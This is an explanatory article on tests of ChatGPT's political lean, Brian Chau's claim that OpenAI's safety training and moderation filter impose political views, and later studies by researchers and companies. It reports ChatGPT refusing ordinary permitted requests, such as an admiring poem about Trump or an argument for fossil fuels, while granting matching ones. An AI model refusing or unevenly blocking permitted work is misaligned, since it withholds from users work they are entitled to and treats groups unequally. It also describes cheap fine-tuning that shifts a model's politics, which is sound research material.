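# ChatGPT's political bias and the partisan politics of AI safety

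## What did early tests of ChatGPT's politics find?

The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. More than a million people tried it in the first five days, and some of them soon noticed that its answers to political questions tended to lean left. David Rozado, a researcher at the New Zealand Institute of Skills and Technology, gave it political quizzes and published the results. Other users posted screenshots in which ChatGPT told a joke about men and then declined to tell one about women.

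The complaints became an argument about AI safety because OpenAI described much of the training and filtering behind ChatGPT's answers as safety work. "Safety" can refer to content safety, which means limits on what a model says, such as rules against hateful or harassing text, or to catastrophic-risk safety, which means work to prevent large-scale harm from advanced AI, such as loss of human control. The early tests bear only on content safety. But Brian Chau, who writes the newsletter From the New World, soon argued that OpenAI's safety measures were imposing political views. His argument raised the prospect of AI safety as a whole becoming a partisan issue, with supporters of opposing parties clearly divided over it.

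### How OpenAI made ChatGPT

OpenAI trained ChatGPT in stages. In the first, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large collection of text. The blog post *Collections* (2023) gives the collection's reported size as 570 gigabytes and says it includes nothing from after 2021. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a piece of text but has not been trained to act as an assistant.

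Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, turns the base model into a chatbot that answers questions. OpenAI's trainers first wrote prompts and suitable replies for the model to imitate. They then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model produced several replies to the same prompt, people ranked them from best to worst, and a second model learned to predict those rankings. OpenAI adjusted the chatbot so that its replies would score well with this second model. If raters mark down crude jokes about women more often than crude jokes about men, the chatbot's behaviour will shift to match, even on requests no rater saw and without anyone writing a rule against jokes about women.

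A moderation filter is separate software that scores a text in several categories, such as hate, threats or self-harm, and flags it if a score passes a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more hateful text but also more harmless text. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) describes how companies use such filters as a last step to keep flagged text from reaching the reader. OpenAI wrote in its launch post for ChatGPT that it was using one to "warn or block certain types of unsafe content", and that it expected the filter to miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content.

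ChatGPT's explanation of why it will not tell a joke comes from the trained model, while a warning or a blocked message comes from the filter. Rozado tested both the model and the filter. A lopsided filter would not show that the model's own answers are lopsided, or the reverse.

### The quizzes

Rozado used political orientation tests, which are questionnaires that place a respondent on a political scale. UnHerd (2022), a British opinion site, dates his first newsletter post to 5 December 2022. The Decoder's *ChatGPT has left-wing bias* dates the testing to 5 and 6 December, and Rozado later dated the analysis to 6 December. Both dates are probably right. A forum thread, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Large Language Models, and Image Synthesis*, records three more quiz results arriving after the first, so Rozado seems to have published the post on the 5th and then added to it.

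The first quiz was the Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz, and the three additions were the Political Compass Test, the World's Smallest Political Quiz and the Political Spectrum Quiz. According to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, the Pew quiz has 16 questions and sorts people along a single line from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative", while the Political Compass has 62 and scores economic and social views separately. Rozado's (2022) *Where Does ChatGPT Fall on the Political Compass?*, an article in the magazine Reason, reported that all four quizzes classed ChatGPT's answers as left-leaning. ChatGPT's result on the Pew quiz was "establishment liberal". Its answers opposed the death penalty and favoured abortion rights, a minimum wage, more immigration and higher taxes on the rich. Some went beyond mainstream American liberalism,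 such as the answer that people who refuse to work should still be entitled to benefits.

Later that month Rozado ran the four quizzes again, on the version of ChatGPT dated 15 December, and found the answers closer to the centre. Rozado wrote in a newsletter, quoted by The Decoder, that three of the four results had moved, but gave the number as two in the published paper. Rozado took the change as a sign that OpenAI was correcting the lean, and welcomed the effort to give arguments on both sides.

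That reading did not last. In January Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 tests, 14 in English and one in Spanish, and published the results in March as *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (2023). Rozado pasted in each question with its permitted answers, often adding the words "please choose one of the following". This format, called forced choice, makes the model pick one of the listed options. ChatGPT's answers were rated left-leaning on 14 of the tests and moderate on the other, the Nolan Test.

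Rozado's count of 14 out of 15 combines results from two versions of ChatGPT. Rozado gave most of the tests to the version of 9 January 2023, but it refused to answer some of the Pew questions, so Rozado used a complete set of Pew answers from the 15 December version. On the January version alone, the score is 13 out of 14. The 15 tests are also not fully independent, since six come from a single website, IDRlabs, and two of those are English and Spanish versions of the same political coordinates test. This suggests treating the count as one solid finding rather than 14 separate ones. These problems don't change the direction of the result, which is very consistent, and German researchers who put 630 political statements to ChatGPT around the same time also found a left-libertarian lean.

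A more basic worry is that few people ask a chatbot to choose from a list of permitted answers. Rozado (2025) later conceded in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that this forced-choice format does not reflect typical use.

Rozado was most bothered by the mismatch between these scores and ChatGPT's replies to direct questions about its politics. It usually said that it had none and simply provided facts. Rozado objected to a chatbot professing neutrality while taking sides on matters such as abortion or the death penalty, which evidence alone cannot settle, but not to one stating that vaccines do not cause autism.

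Rozado thought the training text was the most likely cause of ChatGPT's left-leaning answers. Internet text draws heavily on news outlets, universities and social media, most of whose professional staff lean left, and a model that learns to predict their writing could pick up their assumptions. Rozado also relayed a suggestion from the AI researcher Álvaro Barbero Jiménez that the human raters might have been unrepresentative and have built their own views into the rankings. *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* adds two other possible causes, slanted instructions to the raters and design choices in the model and its filters. Chau, in a piece for UnHerd (2022), emphasized explicit OpenAI policies. A quiz can't distinguish between these explanations because it tests only the finished model.

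Rozado also fine-tuned an OpenAI model closely related to ChatGPT on 354 right-leaning answers to test questions and 224 longer right-leaning replies, plus machine-made rewordings of the questions. The computing cost less than $300. The new model, which he named RightWingGPT, gave consistently right-leaning results on tests not used in training. A small amount of fine-tuning can therefore override a model's previous political lean. This makes it plausible that OpenAI's fine-tuning affected ChatGPT's politics, but it isn't evidence that it did.

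### The moderation filter

Around the end of January 2023, Rozado then tested OpenAI's filter, using a method described in *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), a brief for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Rozado combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 insulting sentences about each demographic group, changing only the group's name from one set to the next. The filter gave each sentence a hate score between 0 and 1, and Rozado compared the groups' average scores.

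Insults to women scored well above the same insults to men. Insults to liberals scored above insults to conservatives, and insults to Democrats above insults to Republicans. The gender gap was the largest. Whether a sentence named women or men accounted for 7.8 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 6.6 per cent for a set of labels for the left and right and 2.4 per cent for the party labels. Most of the variation came from which insult the sentence contained, but each insult appeared once for every group, so the choice of insults cannot explain the gaps. Rozado got similar results with other templates and with lists of 26 to 820 adjectives.

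Of 78 group labels, insults about "disabled people" drew the highest scores from the filter and those about "wealthy people" the lowest. Women came 21st and men 51st. Liberals were 58th, conservatives 66th, Democrats 72nd and Republicans 77th, so insults about all the political groups scored low, and each label on the right ranked below its counterpart on the left. Rozado thought the ranking roughly matched left-wing ideas about which groups are vulnerable, but acknowledged that the elderly, the poor and the uneducated were exceptions because they all ranked low. Other results also fit poorly, as "Blacks" came second but "African Americans" 19th, and whites placed just above Native Americans. The filter seems to have reacted to particular words as well as to the groups they name, as one might expect of software that learned from examples of real abuse.

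Rozado fed the sentences to the filter, although Daily Caller News Foundation's *Popular AI Less Likely To Flag 'Hateful Content' That Targets Whites, Republicans* reported that he had fed them to ChatGPT. The results don't show what ChatGPT itself would write about men or Republicans. They also compare average scores, and how many sentences a product flags depends on where its makers set the threshold. Within those limits, this is the best-controlled of the early tests.

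### Jokes and poems

In the examples that spread furthest on social media, ChatGPT refused a request about one group or person but granted the same request about another.

The first tests asked ChatGPT for jokes about men and women. By 28 January 2023, a press article, *Woke ChatGPT's 'built-in ideological bias' could do more harm than good* (2023), had described users who got jokes about men but were told that jokes about women were "derogatory or demeaning". One of the few users to explain how they ran the test posted in a forum thread, *Culture War Roundup for the week of January 23, 2023* (2023). This user opened a new chat for each request and posted the first reply, giving one trial per request. ChatGPT made a pun about a man who put his money in a blender, but refused to joke about women.

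On 31 January, Henry Brechter, managing editor of the media-ratings site AllSides, opened a new account and asked ChatGPT to write poems admiring Joe Biden and Donald Trump. According to AllSides' *Biased AI?*, ChatGPT wrote the Biden poem but answered the Trump request with a statement about neutrality. Snopes, a fact-checking site, reported the same contrast that day. A tweet showing it on 1 February drew 29 million views. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and since cut ties with it, replied that it was "a serious concern". Two days after the tweet, Thapa (2023) wrote in *I asked ChatGPT to write a poem on Narendra Modi* that ChatGPT had fixed the problem. If so, the fix didn't work consistently, because The College Fix's *ChatGPT or Chat SOS?*, from about March, describes the same refusal for Trump and five admiring stanzas for Biden.

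Later in 2023, after OpenAI had released its GPT-4 model to paying users, two news reports described ChatGPT treating jokes about Muslims and Jews differently. Ynetnews' *ChatGPT avoids Muslim jokes, but antisemitic ones are fine* found that GPT-4 consistently refused jokes about Muslims but readily told jokes about Jews, some of them antisemitic. The free version, which ran on the older GPT-3.5, refused both. Itamar Golan, who runs an AI security company, told Ynetnews that OpenAI had made GPT-4 less cautious after users complained that its predecessor was too "woke". If he is right, the unequal treatment may have appeared because OpenAI relaxed an even-handed caution for some groups but not others. The College Fix's *ChatGPT tells jokes about Jews, won't produce jokes about Muslims* reports that Jerry Coyne, a retired University of Chicago biologist, got similar results. ChatGPT joked about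 Jews, Christians, Hindus and atheists but not about Muslims. It also refused jokes about Mormons, a group the American left does not obviously favour.

For *How ChatGPT inadvertently learned to avoid talking about Trump*, a report for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2023) asked people who worked at OpenAI whether the company had told ChatGPT to avoid Trump. They said that no rule or training had targeted him and that they could not work out why ChatGPT refused. They used the term "refusals" for cases like this, in which ChatGPT declined to answer when it should have. Albergotti suggested that raters would have marked down inflammatory replies of every kind and that, because much of the internet's writing about Trump is inflammatory, the model may have learned to treat his name itself as a warning sign.

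The mechanism is plausible because what a model learns from RLHF in one case carries over to others. But it is a guess, and the denial comes from unnamed employees of the company under criticism. Albergotti also reports that a conservative commentator, Alexander Zubatov, thought the stock disclaimers looked "hard coded". The two views are partly compatible. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told Guynn (2023), in *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?*, that ChatGPT's training taught it to sidestep charged political topics and to take care with questions about marginalised groups. Such general lessons could produce a refusal for Trump and a poem for Biden without anyone at OpenAI intending the difference. OpenAI did not defend the outcome. In a statement that Bass (2023) reported for Bloomberg on 16 February, the company said that ChatGPT sometimes "refuses outputs that it shouldn't".

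### Why one screenshot proves little

ChatGPT chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose it refused half of all joke requests at random, regardless of the group. If a thousand people each asked for one joke about women and one about men, about 250 would see it refuse the joke about women and tell the one about men. Their screenshots would look like proof of a double standard. Another 250 would see the reverse, and the rest would see both requests treated the same way and have little reason to post. The public's impression would then depend on which screenshots people chose to share.

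ChatGPT's answers were indeed inconsistent. When PolitiFact tried it as a fact-checker, asking the same question twice sometimes produced two different verdicts. Rob Lownie of UnHerd repeated one of Rozado's quiz items, "The freer the market, the freer the people". ChatGPT disagreed both times, but it answered "Strongly disagree" to Lownie and "Disagree" to Rozado.

Repeating the prompts deals with the problem. If a user asks for each joke five times, in fresh chats, and ChatGPT refuses all five about women and tells all five about men, the odds of getting that result from coin flips are about one in a thousand. Repetition does not help if the user first searches for a prompt that gives the desired result. The forum poster with the blender joke gave a second example, about the merits of having more men or more women in a workplace, and admitted that it was the third wording tried. The first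 two had produced reasonable answers.

Few of the refusal reports meet this standard. The forum joke and Brechter's test of the poems were each a single pair. Several people got the same result for Trump and Biden over some weeks, which is some evidence, but an outlet that got both poems would have had nothing to report. Coyne reworded the request for Muslim jokes in various ways and was refused each time, and Ynetnews described GPT-4's behaviour as consistent, but neither report gives a count. Rozado retook some of the quizzes by hand and saw only mild variation, but said that limits on the use of ChatGPT had prevented a proper check. Later tests were more careful. Brookings' *The politics of AI* (April 2023) used a new chat for every query, and Motoki and colleagues (2023) collected 100 answers to each question.

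## How did Brian Chau argue that safety training imposes political views?

Rozado thought that ChatGPT had mostly picked up its lean from its training text. Chau agreed that this might be part of the cause but argued that OpenAI's policies had added to the lean. He made the case in an article for UnHerd on 20 December 2022 and then in a series about OpenAI in his newsletter. He claimed that OpenAI's moderation filter treats unwelcome facts about groups as hate, and that OpenAI has a method for training political values into a model. The method is cheap, so whoever controls a model can choose its politics. Chau relied on OpenAI's research papers for much of this, which makes it fairly easy to check.

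### The filter and the word "hate"

Chau began with an example from the writer Richard Hanania. Chau took it as evidence that ChatGPT withholds politically inconvenient facts that scientists accept, and he attributed this to the filter. He did not object to limits on threats or on sexual content involving minors, but he did object to the "hate" category, because he thought people had often stretched that word to censor opinions, and even facts, that conflict with progressive views.

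Chau's evidence came from *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), in which OpenAI staff described the filter. He quoted a passage about artificial training sentences such as "X is selfish". OpenAI labelled the sentence hateful if X was a real group, such as Latinos, and safe if X was an object, such as a black blanket. Chau noted that in the World Values Survey, Americans describe themselves as more self-interested than people of some other nationalities do. He inferred that the filter would probably classify a report of such differences as hate.

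Chau left out the sentence that explains what "the issue" was. Earlier versions of the filter had confidently rated the bare phrase "black women." as hateful. Markov and colleagues found a similar problem with "all immigrants.", probably because 17 of the 21 training examples containing that phrase were hateful. They wrote the artificial sentences to teach the filter that neither a group's name nor a negative adjective is hateful by itself, so that it would stop flagging harmless mentions of minorities. This seems to have helped. Adding 69,000 such examples raised the filter's score for detecting hateful text from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect.

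This weakens Chau's use of the quotation more than his underlying worry. The artificial sentences do train the filter to treat negative generalisations about groups as hateful, and the paper's definition of hate makes no exception for true ones. It does exempt neutral statements about a group and hateful remarks quoted in order to comment on them. Under those rules, a table of survey results should pass, "Americans are selfish" probably should not, and a blunt one-line summary of the survey could be judged either way. The definition also covers abuse of "specific chosen groups" without naming the groups. Chau was right that a lot depends on judgements like these. A month later, Rozado tested the filter with insults of much the same form and found uneven scores.

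A filter can treat groups unevenly without a political policy behind it. Markov and colleagues conceded that the filter might still give higher hate scores to text containing the word "gay". They blamed biases in their internet data and said they had not managed to remove the problem completely. A filter that learns from real abuse will tend to be most sensitive about the groups that receive the most abuse.

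Chau's account has a more basic gap. If ChatGPT wrote its own refusals to Hanania's questions, those refusals came from the trained model, not the filter. The filter might have influenced the model indirectly, since developers can use such software to clean training data, but Chau did not show that OpenAI did this for ChatGPT.

### Who was responsible?

Chau looked up the filter's eight authors and found no overt partisans. One was interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and another had been a consultant at McKinsey. He concluded that the pressure came from laws and outside organisations rather than from employees who wanted to censor people. In support, he quoted another paper, co-written by someone at OpenAI, that recommended the legal idea of "protected classes" as a starting point for thinking about bias in language models. Hanania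 had argued that discrimination law discourages companies from stating true but unwelcome findings, and Chau thought this applied to OpenAI.

OpenAI's instructions to the people who rated ChatGPT's answers prohibited hate "based on a protected characteristic", a phrase borrowed from discrimination law. But a company can borrow a legal category without any legal duty to do so, and Chau cited no statute or court ruling that required OpenAI to filter a chatbot's statements about groups. Markov and colleagues mention that some customers want control over a model's output to reduce the risk to their brands. That commercial motive would be enough to explain a cautious filter, though it doesn't rule out legal worries as well.

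### "Values-based training"

Since the filter cannot write ChatGPT's answers, Chau proposed in the first part of his newsletter series that they came from what he called "values-based training". *OpenAI's bias 'correction' explained*, a forum post summarising his argument, traces the idea to OpenAI work that Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison (2021) published as *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*.

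Solaiman and Dennison chose eight sensitive topics, including health, terrorism, injustice and political opinion, and wrote down the position they wanted a model to take on each. They wrote 80 questions and hired a professional writer to answer them in line with those positions. Seventy questions covered broad subjects such as history, science and government policy, and the other ten, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", covered topics on which the model had done badly. They then fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, on the questions and answers.

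The researchers asked the original and retrained models 40 new questions. Human raters, who did not know which model wrote which answer, scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position. The largest model's average rose from 2.38 to 3.58 on political questions, such as whether Democrats or Republicans are better, and from 2.79 to 3.87 on questions about injustice and inequality. Most of its scores on arithmetic and language tasks changed by less than one percentage point. Chau was therefore right that a very small set of examples can shift the values a model expresses.

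It is harder to say whether these values were partisan. The stated position on politics was "Nonpartisan unless undermining human rights or law", together with opposition to interference in democratic processes. The exception for human rights is large, because Americans disagree about what counts as a human right. The model was also supposed to oppose "human injustices and inequalities", and many conservatives would not oppose every inequality. Some of the comments on sample answers also lean left. One retrained model attributed the high share of black and brown people in American prisons to poverty and the legacy of slavery, and Solaiman and Dennison criticised the answer for not mentioning systemic racism in the justice system.

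However, their list of protected groups explicitly includes majority groups, as well as political opinion and veteran status. They described their positions as the product of one American viewpoint and wrote that no single entity should have the power to decide how models everywhere behave. The document reads like the work of people who wanted to be nonpartisan but held some progressive assumptions about what that involved.

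Nothing public shows that OpenAI used PALMS in ChatGPT. Solaiman and Dennison made their dataset for research, more than a year before ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), the company's account of how it shaped ChatGPT, does not mention PALMS. PALMS is supervised fine-tuning on written answers, which was also the first step in ChatGPT's fine-tuning, but OpenAI then used RLHF, which is not part of PALMS. PALMS is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI could do in 2021 and what some of its staff thought worth doing, but weak evidence of why ChatGPT gave any particular answer.

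### Cheap to impose, cheap to undo

In his next instalment for From the New World, *Why it’s easy to Brainwash ChatGPT (OpenAI series, Part 2)*, Chau argued that a model such as GPT-3 can already write from many political viewpoints after pretraining, because its training data includes text from all of them. Later training therefore only has to make it favour one viewpoint on certain subjects. He suggested that this happens through the model's attention mechanism, which determines how much weight each part of a text gets, but admitted that this was only an explanation that fitted the available results.

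Solaiman and Dennison had suggested something similar. Their retrained models did better even though 34 of the 40 test questions had no close match among the 80 training questions. They speculated that the models were drawing on pretraining text that already showed the desired behaviour. They also said that the method could, in theory, support nearly any position.

Chau took this to mean that anyone with access to a model could reverse its politics at little cost. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) describes PALMS as taking a lot of labour, time and money. The two accounts differ mostly over whether to count the human work. Training a model on 80 answers takes little computing, but people have to agree on the positions, write the answers and judge the results. Rozado's RightWingGPT, which was made cheaply, supports Chau on the cost of computing.

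Ordinary users can't retrain ChatGPT, however. Chau's solution was open-source models, which anyone can copy and modify, and which he thought were usually only 6 to 12 months behind the best. He expected a much harder fight over which models existing institutions would use to audit taxes, teach children or assist the police. In UnHerd he had warned that AI in the wrong hands might "permanently catechise a particular ideology". If retraining is as easy as he says, any permanence would have to come from those institutions rather than from the technology.

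### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded to the wider criticism on 16 February 2023, saying that many of the complaints about biased or objectionable answers were valid. It also published part of its instructions to its human raters, whom it calls reviewers. According to OpenAI, the instructions were "explicit that reviewers should not favor any political group", and any biases that emerged anyway were "bugs, not features".

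The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* reproduces the main instructions for how ChatGPT should handle political topics. ChatGPT should offer to describe the views of different people and movements when asked about a controversial subject, without siding with a party or judging one group as good or bad. If a user asks for an argument for a position, it should generally write one unless the position is inflammatory or dangerous, which the instructions define as promoting ideas, actions or crimes that led to massive loss of life, such as genocide or slavery. ChatGPT may still describe arguments people made for such positions in the past.

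Under one example in the instructions, ChatGPT should provide an argument for using more fossil fuels "without qualifiers" if a user requests one. Yet right-wing outlets had reported ChatGPT refusing that request. In this case the model didn't follow a written policy that called for the behaviour conservatives wanted, which fits OpenAI's description of a bug better than Chau's description of an explicit policy.

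Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*, reported for Fortune that the instructions dated from July 2022 but that OpenAI had updated them in December, after ChatGPT's launch, so it may have added the fossil fuel example in response to complaints. OpenAI also released only a portion of the instructions, and the reviewers may not have evenly applied the rule against favouring any group. OpenAI acknowledged this risk, promised clearer guidance on bias and controversial figures, and said it was working to publish aggregate information about who the reviewers were.

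OpenAI also proposed letting users customise ChatGPT within limits, even if its staff strongly disagreed with some of the results. Soon afterwards, its president, Greg Brockman, told The Information, a technology news site, that "we made a mistake", referring to the company's slowness in offering this customisation. He still thought there were some lines that AI should never cross, which leaves open who decides where those lines are.

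### The comparison with social media

Chau saw the dispute as a continuation of earlier ones about online platforms. In UnHerd he named Twitter and PayPal as companies where managers' political preferences had displaced the founders' visions. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen drew the parallel more directly in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, arguing that the pressure to suppress hate speech and misinformation on social media was moving to AI under the name of "alignment". Alignment is also the usual term for making advanced AI systems do what people intend, so his version of the argument covers catastrophic-risk safety as well as content safety.

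Safety training does resemble content moderation on platforms. In both cases, a private company writes the rules and publishes only some of them. The rules rely on vague categories, such as "hate" on a platform and "inflammatory" in OpenAI's instructions. Enforcement is uneven, and people notice the mistakes that go against their own side.

But the charge of censorship is weaker against OpenAI than against a platform that deletes people's posts, because a user can still write a joke that ChatGPT refuses to write. A chatbot's answers are the company's own product, and in that respect OpenAI is more like a newspaper deciding what to print than like Twitter deciding what to take down.

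It also makes neutrality harder. A platform can leave a post alone, but a chatbot has to respond somehow, even if only by refusing, and its developers cannot avoid influencing how it responds. Blaze Media quotes Andreessen's complaint that the leading chatbots sound like "the worst HR person in the world". He is objecting to this kind of influence, here on the chatbots' tone, rather than to the removal of any user's speech.

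The filter is a partial exception, because OpenAI offers it to outside developers, who can use it to check what people write as well as what a model writes. A forum that used it to delete posts would be moderating speech in the ordinary sense, and the uneven scores Rozado found would directly affect the people posting.

### The Alliance for the Future manifesto

In 2024 Chau brought these complaints into a campaign against AI regulation. In his manifesto for Alliance for the Future, a new lobbying group in Washington, he opposed new agencies and licensing schemes for AI and accused "well-funded activists" of spreading panic. He wanted the law to punish harmful uses such as fraud, whatever tools the criminal used, and to leave the technology alone. He called AI "the Free Speech Issue of the Decade", arguing that it would reach further than social media because social media would itself run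 on AI and AI would also spread into science, manufacturing and defence.

The section's main example is Gemini, Google's AI model. In February 2024, users found that Gemini produced racially diverse pictures when they asked for German soldiers of the Second World War or America's founding fathers. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Douthat (2024) discussed the affair in a New York Times column, *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?*, using an imagined 1950s science fiction story about a "Truth Engine" that could answer any question.

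Gemini is a better example for Chau than most of the ChatGPT cases, because Google admitted that deliberate tuning had caused the problem. The manifesto also blames the government, saying that Google's paper on Gemini "directly references the Biden Executive Order on AI as motivating its content policies". The sentence it quotes as proof says only that Google had selected "external groups" for their expertise in various areas, including areas outlined in the executive order, in a set of White House commitments and in the Bletchley Declaration.

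That sentence is about how Google chose outside testers, and it doesn't describe Gemini's content policies or say that the order motivated them. Two of the three documents were not American law, since the commitments were voluntary promises by AI companies and the declaration was a joint statement by governments at a summit in Britain. The executive order did tell federal agencies to guard against discrimination by AI, so it may have influenced Google, but the quotation isn't evidence that it did. The manifesto's other evidence, an interview from the publication Pirate Wires, suggests that the cause was within Google itself. An unnamed person close to Gemini's safety work said the team spent perhaps half of its engineering hours on diversity.

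The weak link matters because Chau uses Gemini to connect the dispute over political bias with the one over AI safety rules. If Google's own choices produced the pictures, they are a reason to criticise Google or to want more competing models, which Chau also wanted. They are not much of a reason to oppose, say, a rule that companies must test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon. The manifesto touches on a better argument when it warns against laws that would give "censorship powers to the executive branch". A government that can refuse to license a model could use that power to influence what the model says about politics. This concern applies to an administration of either party, regardless of who was to blame for Gemini.

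## Do the tests show a real political lean, and does safety training cause it?

Chau's argument depends on the claims that chatbots lean left and that their makers' safety measures are partly responsible. Later research supports the first claim fairly well, although the quizzes that began the dispute exaggerate how readily a chatbot takes sides. There is much less evidence for the second claim.

### What forced choice measures

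The Political Compass has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. Unless pressed, a chatbot may decline to give an opinion or describe several, so a tester who wants a score has to make it choose an answer. The score shows which way the model leans when forced to choose, but not how often it takes sides in ordinary use.

*More human than human* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2023) compared a model's default answers to the Political Compass with its answers when asked to respond as an average Democrat or an average Republican. The default answers correlated at 0.96 with the Democrat's and −0.12 with the Republican's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. They also closely matched those of an imagined Lula supporter in Brazil and an imagined Labour supporter in Britain. On 62 non-political questions,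 the default answers closely matched both the Democrat's and the Republican's.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* (AI Snake Oil) that the study had tested text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and not ChatGPT. When they asked ChatGPT for its opinion on the same 62 statements, the GPT-4 version declined to give one in 52 cases and answered directly in 5. The free version, on GPT-3.5, declined in 33 and answered directly in 24. When they made ChatGPT pick from a list, both versions answered directly about 80 per cent of the time.

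Motoki and colleagues got an answer every time, using a prompt that ruled out explanations and asked for a list showing each statement, the model's choice, an average Democrat's choice and an average Republican's choice. This layout was a worse problem than the choice of model, because when another critic, Colin Fraser, swapped the order of the two parties, the model agreed with Republicans most of the time. The correlation of 0.96 may therefore reflect the prompt more than the model's politics. A follow-up by Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) used the paid version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-4, so the complaint about the wrong model doesn't apply to it.

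Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested how much the format matters. They showed ten models the statements and the four answers without requiring a choice. Three of the four GPT models never picked an answer, and the other did once. Even the model that answered most often, from the French company Mistral, failed to pick one about a quarter of the time. Of 100 unusable replies the researchers read, 63 gave arguments for both sides and only 6 were outright refusals. The researchers then pressed the models to choose, at the extreme by warning that the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die. GPT-4 still hardly ever chose, but GPT-3.5 chose for at least 80 per cent of the statements.

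Small changes in wording also affected the results. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the researchers asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when they asked for its "view". Across ten such rewordings, its position on the Compass varied by more than the distance between where the test's website placed Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 argue its position in free text, such as a blog post, it switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements. About two thirds of the changes on economic questions moved it to the right. But it never switched from disagreeing to agreeing, so the cause could be a general tendency to disagree in free text.

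In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado defended the quizzes. He gave 11 tests to 24 chatbots, ten times each, with randomly varied instructions. Most of the tests placed the chatbots left of centre, and the Nolan Test was again the exception. Scores typically varied by only about 8 per cent between attempts. Rozado accepted the objection to forced choice but rejected the comparison with a spinning arrow, because the results stayed much the same when the tests were repeated.

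The two sets of results are compatible. In the rewording experiment, the scores for GPT-3.5 and Mistral varied a lot but stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart. Quizzes seem to measure the direction of the lean fairly well but its size poorly. Later quiz studies found the same direction. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) puts every model it covers in the left-libertarian quarter, and *Large Means Left* (2025) reports a left lean that grows with model size. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still uses the Compass but presents the scores only as evidence of how models answer in that format.

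### How supporters of both parties rate the answers

Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied free-form answers instead of quiz responses. They asked 24 models 30 political questions, such as whether the United States should keep the death penalty, and showed the answers to Americans without naming the models. The study collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 people, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

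Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a left slant in models from all eight companies in the study, and Democrats in models from seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. The average ratings for Google's models and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral across all participants.

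This is probably the best evidence that the lean is real, because Democrats have little reason to complain of bias in their own favour. Perceptions can still mislead, since a true statement may sound partisan to someone who dislikes it. The researchers reduced this problem by focusing on questions where people disagree more about values than facts. For example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued against the death penalty because it gives no second chance, but didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. People rated that answer as left-leaning. Instructing the models to stay neutral made their answers seem less slanted, and people trusted them more.

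Models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, had the second-strongest perceived slant. Hall wrote in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that when the team repeated the study in late summer 2025, xAI's Grok came out as the most left-leaning model. Even Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five major models in that round.

### Tests by the companies, and an outside check

OpenAI published its own evaluation in October 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic phrased in five ways, from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. A grading model scored each reply between 0 and 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. It looked for five faults:

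- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's political view
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side of a dispute
- refusing a political request without good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for political bias than their predecessors, none of which had scored above 0.138. Replies showed little bias when questions were neutral and more when they were charged. Charged liberal questions biased replies more than charged conservative ones did.

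The company also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias. That total includes replies that have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political replies could be much higher. If one reply in a thousand were political, an overall rate of 0.01 per cent could mean bias in one political reply out of ten. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions.

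The grader was GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, also used its own model as a judge in an evaluation of "even-handedness" published in November 2025, though it released its materials so that others could run the test. Hall, who advises the rival company Meta on other matters, objected that a model may miss a bias it shares and that the public is unlikely to trust companies that grade their own work. His team had also found that models' ratings of slant often differed from those of ordinary Americans.

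The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit better known for its work on catastrophic risks, provided an outside check. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models matching requests about paired subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. Another model then compared the tone and framing of the two answers. On a scale where 100 per cent means no detectable difference in treatment, GPT-5.5 scored 38 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5 per cent. Among the leading commercial models, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast scored highest, at 47.4 per cent, and its Grok 4.3 scored lowest, at 25.2 per cent.

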